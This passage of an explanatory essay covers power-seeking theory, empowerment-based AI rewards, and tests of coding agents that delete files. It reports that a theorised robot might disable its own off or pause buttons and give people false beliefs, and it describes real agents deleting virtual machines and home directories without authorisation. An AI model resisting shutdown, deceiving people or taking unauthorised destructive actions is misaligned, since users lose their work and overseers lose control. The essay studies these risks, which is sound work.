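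Some of these harms are failures to help. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves the box alone looks harmful by comparison. The trained assistant would have caused no loss compared with one that does nothing, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as the share of cases in which the assistant took something away.

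A separate test on 110 layouts tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The test gave both people equal weight, and the researchers point out that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

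### Adding up many people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a reward for whole populations. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the probability that she would reach goal *g* if she wanted to, given how the robot will act and how people make mistakes. The sum covers all the goals she might have. (The exponent 2 is their preferred value of an adjustable parameter.) If she can choose between two certain outcomes, she has 1 bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses with four different outcomes, she has 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less.

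Because the measure allows for mistakes, adding options doesn't always increase it. Suppose a person tends to pick what she wants but sometimes picks something else, and β is how strongly she tends to pick what she wants. The robot then does best to offer her about e^β − 1 options. At β = 2, that is about six, and she gets what she wants roughly 60 percent of the time.

For similar reasons, the robot sometimes asks the person to confirm an order. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which presents the later version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham (2026) consider a person who makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and discounts each further step at γ = 0.99. The robot should ask for one confirmation before acting, which raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. It shouldn't keep asking forever, because an order that it never carries out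 gives her no power.

The designer gives each person a score of −2^(−ξW) and adds up the scores. The parameter ξ sets how much priority people with the least power get. Heitzig and Potham set it to 1 in the 2025 version, so that no increase in power for one person who already has a choice between two certain outcomes can justify taking away another person's last such choice.

But this protection doesn't extend to larger groups. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so their scores add up to −1.5. If the robot reduces one of them to 0 bits, her score falls to −1. The total still improves if the other two each rise above 2 bits, because each then scores above −0.25. In general, a person's last bit is safe against gains by *k* others only if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect it against gains by eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33.

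The 2025 paper reports only one experiment, a small one set in a grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, a robot trained to increase her power fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, without knowing where she wanted to go.

Heitzig and Potham base much of what they expect from such a robot on analysis instead of tests, and some of it is troubling. The robot would usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. It might give people false beliefs about one another if acting on those beliefs would help them reach more of their goals. It might also gain more power than it gives, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

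They say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since the effects would occur only when they increased people's total power. That defence depends on how well the measure captures power, and people may reasonably object to a machine that lies to them even if the lies help them get what they want. The design partly allows for flaws in the measure. The robot favours actions with high scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has missed some important aspect of power.

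The measure also has the weakness that Krakovna and colleagues found in empowerment. Under one axiom of the 2026 version, a person's power depends only on how attainable her possible goals are, not on what they are. If the widow can no longer visit her husband's grave but can reach a new shopping centre just as reliably, her power is unchanged. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could form beliefs about people's actual goals and give more weight to the likely ones. This would help with the grave, but the robot would again have to learn what people value.

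### Keeping every choice and being worse off

A person can keep all her options while each of them gets worse. If a diner's two favourite restaurants keep the same dishes on the menu but cook them half as well, she has as many choices as before but enjoys them less. Counting her options won't reveal this loss unless someone has listed a well-cooked meal as a separate goal.

Her preferences can also change in ways she would object to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies people's conversations with AI assistants and defines disempowerment partly by whether a person stays true to her own values. An assistant might pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection. She could still vote, speak and spend her money as before, but under this definition the assistant risks disempowering her by substituting its value judgments for her own,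 even if its intentions are good.

The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Someone who relies on a machine may lose a skill and no longer be able to do some things unaided. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't treat every such loss as disempowering, since people often adopt technology so that they no longer need a skill.

Pain is the clearest case. Suppose two people can go to the same places and do the same things equally reliably, but one is always in pain, the other never is, and neither can change this. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so being in the park in pain counts as something a person might want, just as being there without pain does. If the list of possible goals treats the two conditions alike, both people have the same power. To prefer the life without pain, the robot needs the information that pain is bad for people,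 which no count of their options provides.

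## Whether trained agents avoid irreversible actions

Rewarding an agent for avoiding irreversible actions does not guarantee that it will learn to avoid them. The power-seeking theorems concern optimal policies, but training only strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the situations the agent met, and that behaviour may earn nothing in a new situation. Turner and colleagues left extending the theorems to learned policies for future work.

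Turner later came to think the gap was more serious. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post explaining the theorems. He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because he thought it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it.

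The post treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, a training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the agent's neural network, and the trained agent may not aim for reward. A robot rewarded for delivering boxes to the kitchen might learn to deliver boxes, or it might learn to walk to the kitchen. Both behaviors earn the same reward as long as every box goes to the kitchen.

If optimal policies are a poor guide to how trained agents behave, the theorems are equally weak evidence that trained agents will resist being switched off and that they will avoid irreversible changes such as breaking a vase.

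### Retargetable decision-makers

In his note, Turner also mentions a follow-up paper that does not rely on optimal policies, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). It considers any procedure that takes settings, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed way of swapping its settings always turns a decision for the first set into a decision for the second.

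In one example, Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and he picks the outcome to which his settings assign the highest number. Suppose they assign 10 to dying, 5 to one fruit and 0 to the other, so he dies. If we swap dying's number with either fruit's, he goes for that fruit instead. Of the six ways to arrange the numbers, two make him die and four keep him alive.

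The general theorem rests on the same counting argument. Suppose *n* different swaps each turn any setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second, and no two swaps ever produce the same setting. Then each setting that favours the first set has *n* partners of its own that favour the second, so at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set.

This argument does not require the agent to find the best policy. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time, whatever its settings. A procedure that always chooses death is an exception, because changing its settings does not change its choice.

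Whether an agent tends to keep its options open depends largely on whether the settings apply to its moves or to final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. An agent that compares rewards attached to the first moves will pick one of the other four under most settings, and die. An agent that compares final outcomes will climb down under most settings and so keep its options open, because nearly all the outcomes can be reached only by the ladder.

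Turner and Tadepalli then ask when training produces an agent that leaves the game's first room. Suppose the agent earns a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end, and it can find a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If a training algorithm can explore those rooms, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword can turn an agent that stays for the key into one that leaves for the sword. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly for its agents to leave the first room under any such reward. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be far more retargetable. They speculate that, in general, more capable training methods will produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power.

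Their argument improves on the 2021 theorems by accounting for the agent's ability. Training can't teach an agent to preserve options that it never discovers. For example, a robot that has never managed to arrange flowers gains nothing during training from keeping a vase intact, even if it is given flower tasks every day.

But the theorem still relies on counting settings, so Thorstad's objection to counting shuffled rewards applies here too. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the vase to end up whole, because whole and broken vases can still be swapped.

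### Goals that fit the training

Training narrows the range of goals an agent might end up with, but a count over all reward functions doesn't account for this. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals that fit the agent's training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function, and that it behaves optimally for that goal during training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal that meets this condition.

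An agent's training can be compatible with goals the designer never intended. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. This training was compatible with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar place such an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can now reach appeared in training, so swapping their rewards doesn't change how well a goal fits the agent's training. If shutting down is best under one compatible goal, we can get another compatible goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. In their model, the agent gets the shutdown reward only once but can get the other state's reward repeatedly,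 so it stays on under the new goal. If ten states work for this swap, at least ten times as many compatible goals lead the agent to stay on as to shut down.

A state meets the condition if the agent's discounted visits to it can add up to more than one. At γ = 0.9, any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in qualifies. The condition is therefore easy to meet for an agent that gives meaningful weight to the future.

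The other assumptions are stronger. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, a simplification they would like later work to relax. Real training surely favours some goals over others. They also assume that no reward is negative and that shutdown gives a reward only once, whereas the agent in Turner and colleagues' graph kept collecting its reward after switching off. Tarsney counts Krakovna and Kramar's paper among the power-seeking theorems, and says that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to claims about what helps with a wide range of goals.

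The result also applies only to shutdown. Suppose the vase stood in a corner, out of the robot's way, in every training episode. The robot could then have learned a goal that requires the vase to be intact, one that requires it to be broken, or one that ignores it. Training therefore does not determine what the robot will do when the vase is first in its path.

### Why a reset removes the loss

Developers usually train agents in episodes and restore the environment after each one, so anything the agent broke is intact again when the next episode begins. A robot may therefore learn nothing about preserving a vase, even if the vase was in its way throughout training.

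Suppose a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on someone's computer, can delete a cluttered folder instead of sorting it. Deleting the folder raises the agent's chance of finishing the current task by 3 percentage points, but 5 percent of later tasks would need one of the deleted files. (These numbers are invented.) If each training episode is a single task in a fresh copy of the folder, deleting earns 0.03 more reward on average and loses nothing, so training reinforces deletion. If each episode is instead 20 tasks in the same folder, deleting it during the first task still gains 0.03 but loses an average of 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 later tasks. Training then favours keeping the files, provided that the algorithm can trace a failure in the fifteenth task back to a deletion in the first.

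An agent can learn the habit of deleting files without misunderstanding anything, because deletion is harmless when the folder is reset after every task. The habit does harm when the agent later works in a folder that nobody restores. An agent may also mistake such a folder for one that will be reset. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on tests of the company's GPT-5.6 models, notes that a model may behave carelessly when it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.

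Agents trained in environments that reset can still learn caution. Language models first learn from text by people who have permanently lost files and who often recommend backups, so a model can pick up this caution without losing a file itself. Developers can also reward caution directly, and at least one has.

### Tests of coding agents

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run commands that delete or overwrite files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) points out that even a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can lead to permanent loss. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made while the model was working. So when OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, it had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. In one version of the product, OpenAI also added instructions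 for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

To check whether this worked, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives four models' scores on this test and two scores for tasks that involve deleting or reverting files. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts perfectly | Preserves user's work |
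|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The scores in the first column had been rising slowly before the new training. According to a copy of the earlier results on the website OwnYourAI, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, and its next two successors scored 0.70 and 0.75. The score then rose by 0.12 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which suggests that the training and the added instructions made a difference.

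GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor in the other two columns. If training had made it generally reluctant to destroy things, its score for preserving the user's work should presumably have risen too. A more natural explanation is that it learned only the narrower habit of not reverting edits that appear while it works. This isn't conclusive, because an agent cleaning up after a long job also has to remember which changes were its own, and a model that forgot would fail however careful it was. OpenAI later trained its agents for this case too by rewarding them for undoing their own changes while protecting simulated user work, and GPT-5.5 scored much higher.

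Instructions account for some of the care in these results, but it is unclear how much. OpenAI tested and released its earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. In the July 2026 results, Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. Removing the prompts may have caused the drop from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but the two models differ in many other ways. When the test also required the model to complete its task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44.

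These scores show that a model can still fail often at protecting files after being trained specifically to protect them. They don't measure how often users lose work, because OpenAI deliberately places changes where they obstruct the model.

Payments and important messages are also hard to take back, and the role of instructions is clearer for them. OpenAI trains its models to follow a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.99 on high-stakes messages. An agent that follows such a policy pauses before a payment because the policy requires it to, and developers can change this behavior by supplying their own version.

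Anthropic has also reported large improvements. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of its results, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions in production systems 25.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7.

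Despite this improvement, Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its researchers examined the model's internal workings and concluded that it is aware such actions are transgressive while it takes them. If they are right, improving the model's ability to recognise harm would not be enough to prevent such actions.

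### Deletions in ordinary use

OpenAI found one such case while monitoring its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a remote server). The model couldn't find them under the names given, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

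The model could evidently work out afterwards that something might be lost, but this did not stop it from acting. OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to the model being too eager to finish the task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. An agent that put much weight on keeping options open would lean towards caution when it was unsure which machines the user meant. In simulations based on internal use, Sol took seriously objectionable actions, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates remained low. OpenAI observed that instructions emphasising persistence could make the problem worse.

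Other deletions are weaker evidence of what an agent values. In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent reviewing the work misread a variable that stands for the home directory and ran a command to delete everything in that directory.

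OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports of deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the development of Codex, as explaining that the model tries to redefine the home directory variable to point to a temporary folder, then deletes the real home directory by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the model full access to their computers without the usual protections. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI considered such cases extremely rare.

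An agent that cared strongly about keeping files could still make this mistake, but it would have a reason to check the path before running the command. A pattern of unchecked deletions is therefore some evidence that an agent gives little weight to losing files. OpenAI also planned safeguards in the surrounding software to block unauthorised deletions, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. If deletions become rarer because of these safeguards, that will not show that the model has become more careful.

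A change that an agent plans to undo can become permanent if the agent is interrupted. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes reports of a model that deleted a file and rewrote it from scratch when it couldn't apply an edit. If the user interrupts the agent between the deletion and the rewrite, the file is lost. An agent that assumes it will always complete its plan will underestimate this risk.

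### A test that could separate the explanations

An agent might leave a file alone because it was instructed to, because it learned the habit in training, because it is concerned for the user, or because it expects to need the file. None of the scores above distinguishes these explanations, but an experiment could.

Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. It can do this quickly by deleting a large data file that nobody could recover afterward, or more slowly by compressing other files. Its instructions don't mention deletion. The experimenter tells the agent that it will get more tasks later, and varies whether those tasks take place in the same workspace or in a fresh copy with every file restored, and whether they could use the data file.

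An agent that values only its own options has a reason to spare the file in just one of the four conditions.

| Reason for care | Same workspace, file useful | Same workspace, file useless | Fresh copy, file useful | Fresh copy, file useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own options | Spares | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| A trained habit of not deleting | Spares | Spares | Spares | Spares |

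Real agents would show differences in how often they delete the file. Suppose an agent deletes it in 10 percent of runs in the first condition and 40 percent in each of the others. The file's usefulness then reduces deletion by 30 percentage points when the workspace persists and has no effect when it doesn't, as option value predicts. If the rate is 10 percent in all four conditions, the agent's care doesn't depend on what it expects to do later. Repeating the test with a warning against deletion would show how much an instruction reduces the rate.

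Concern for the user could produce the same pattern as option value, because a user who plans to assign tasks involving the file presumably wants it kept. An experimenter can separate the two motives by giving the later tasks to somebody else. If the agent still keeps a file that only a colleague will need, it can't be doing so to preserve its own options.

Varying how many extra steps the slow method takes would also help. If an agent spares the file when this takes one extra step but not when it takes ten, it gives the file some weight, and the point at which it switches measures how much. Adding a backup of the file would show whether the agent responds to irreversibility or just avoids the delete command. The workspace would have to look real, since an agent that suspects the environment is artificial may not believe anyone will need the file.

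This experiment tests whether an agent responds to what it is told about the future. Researchers could test whether such a response can develop without direct reward by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. They would restore the workspace after every task for one copy and after every twenty tasks for the other. If only the second copy becomes careful with files, it learned to be careful because its changes lasted. The researchers should then check whether that copy also tries to stop the user from deleting files the copy might need, because option value gives it a reason to do that too.
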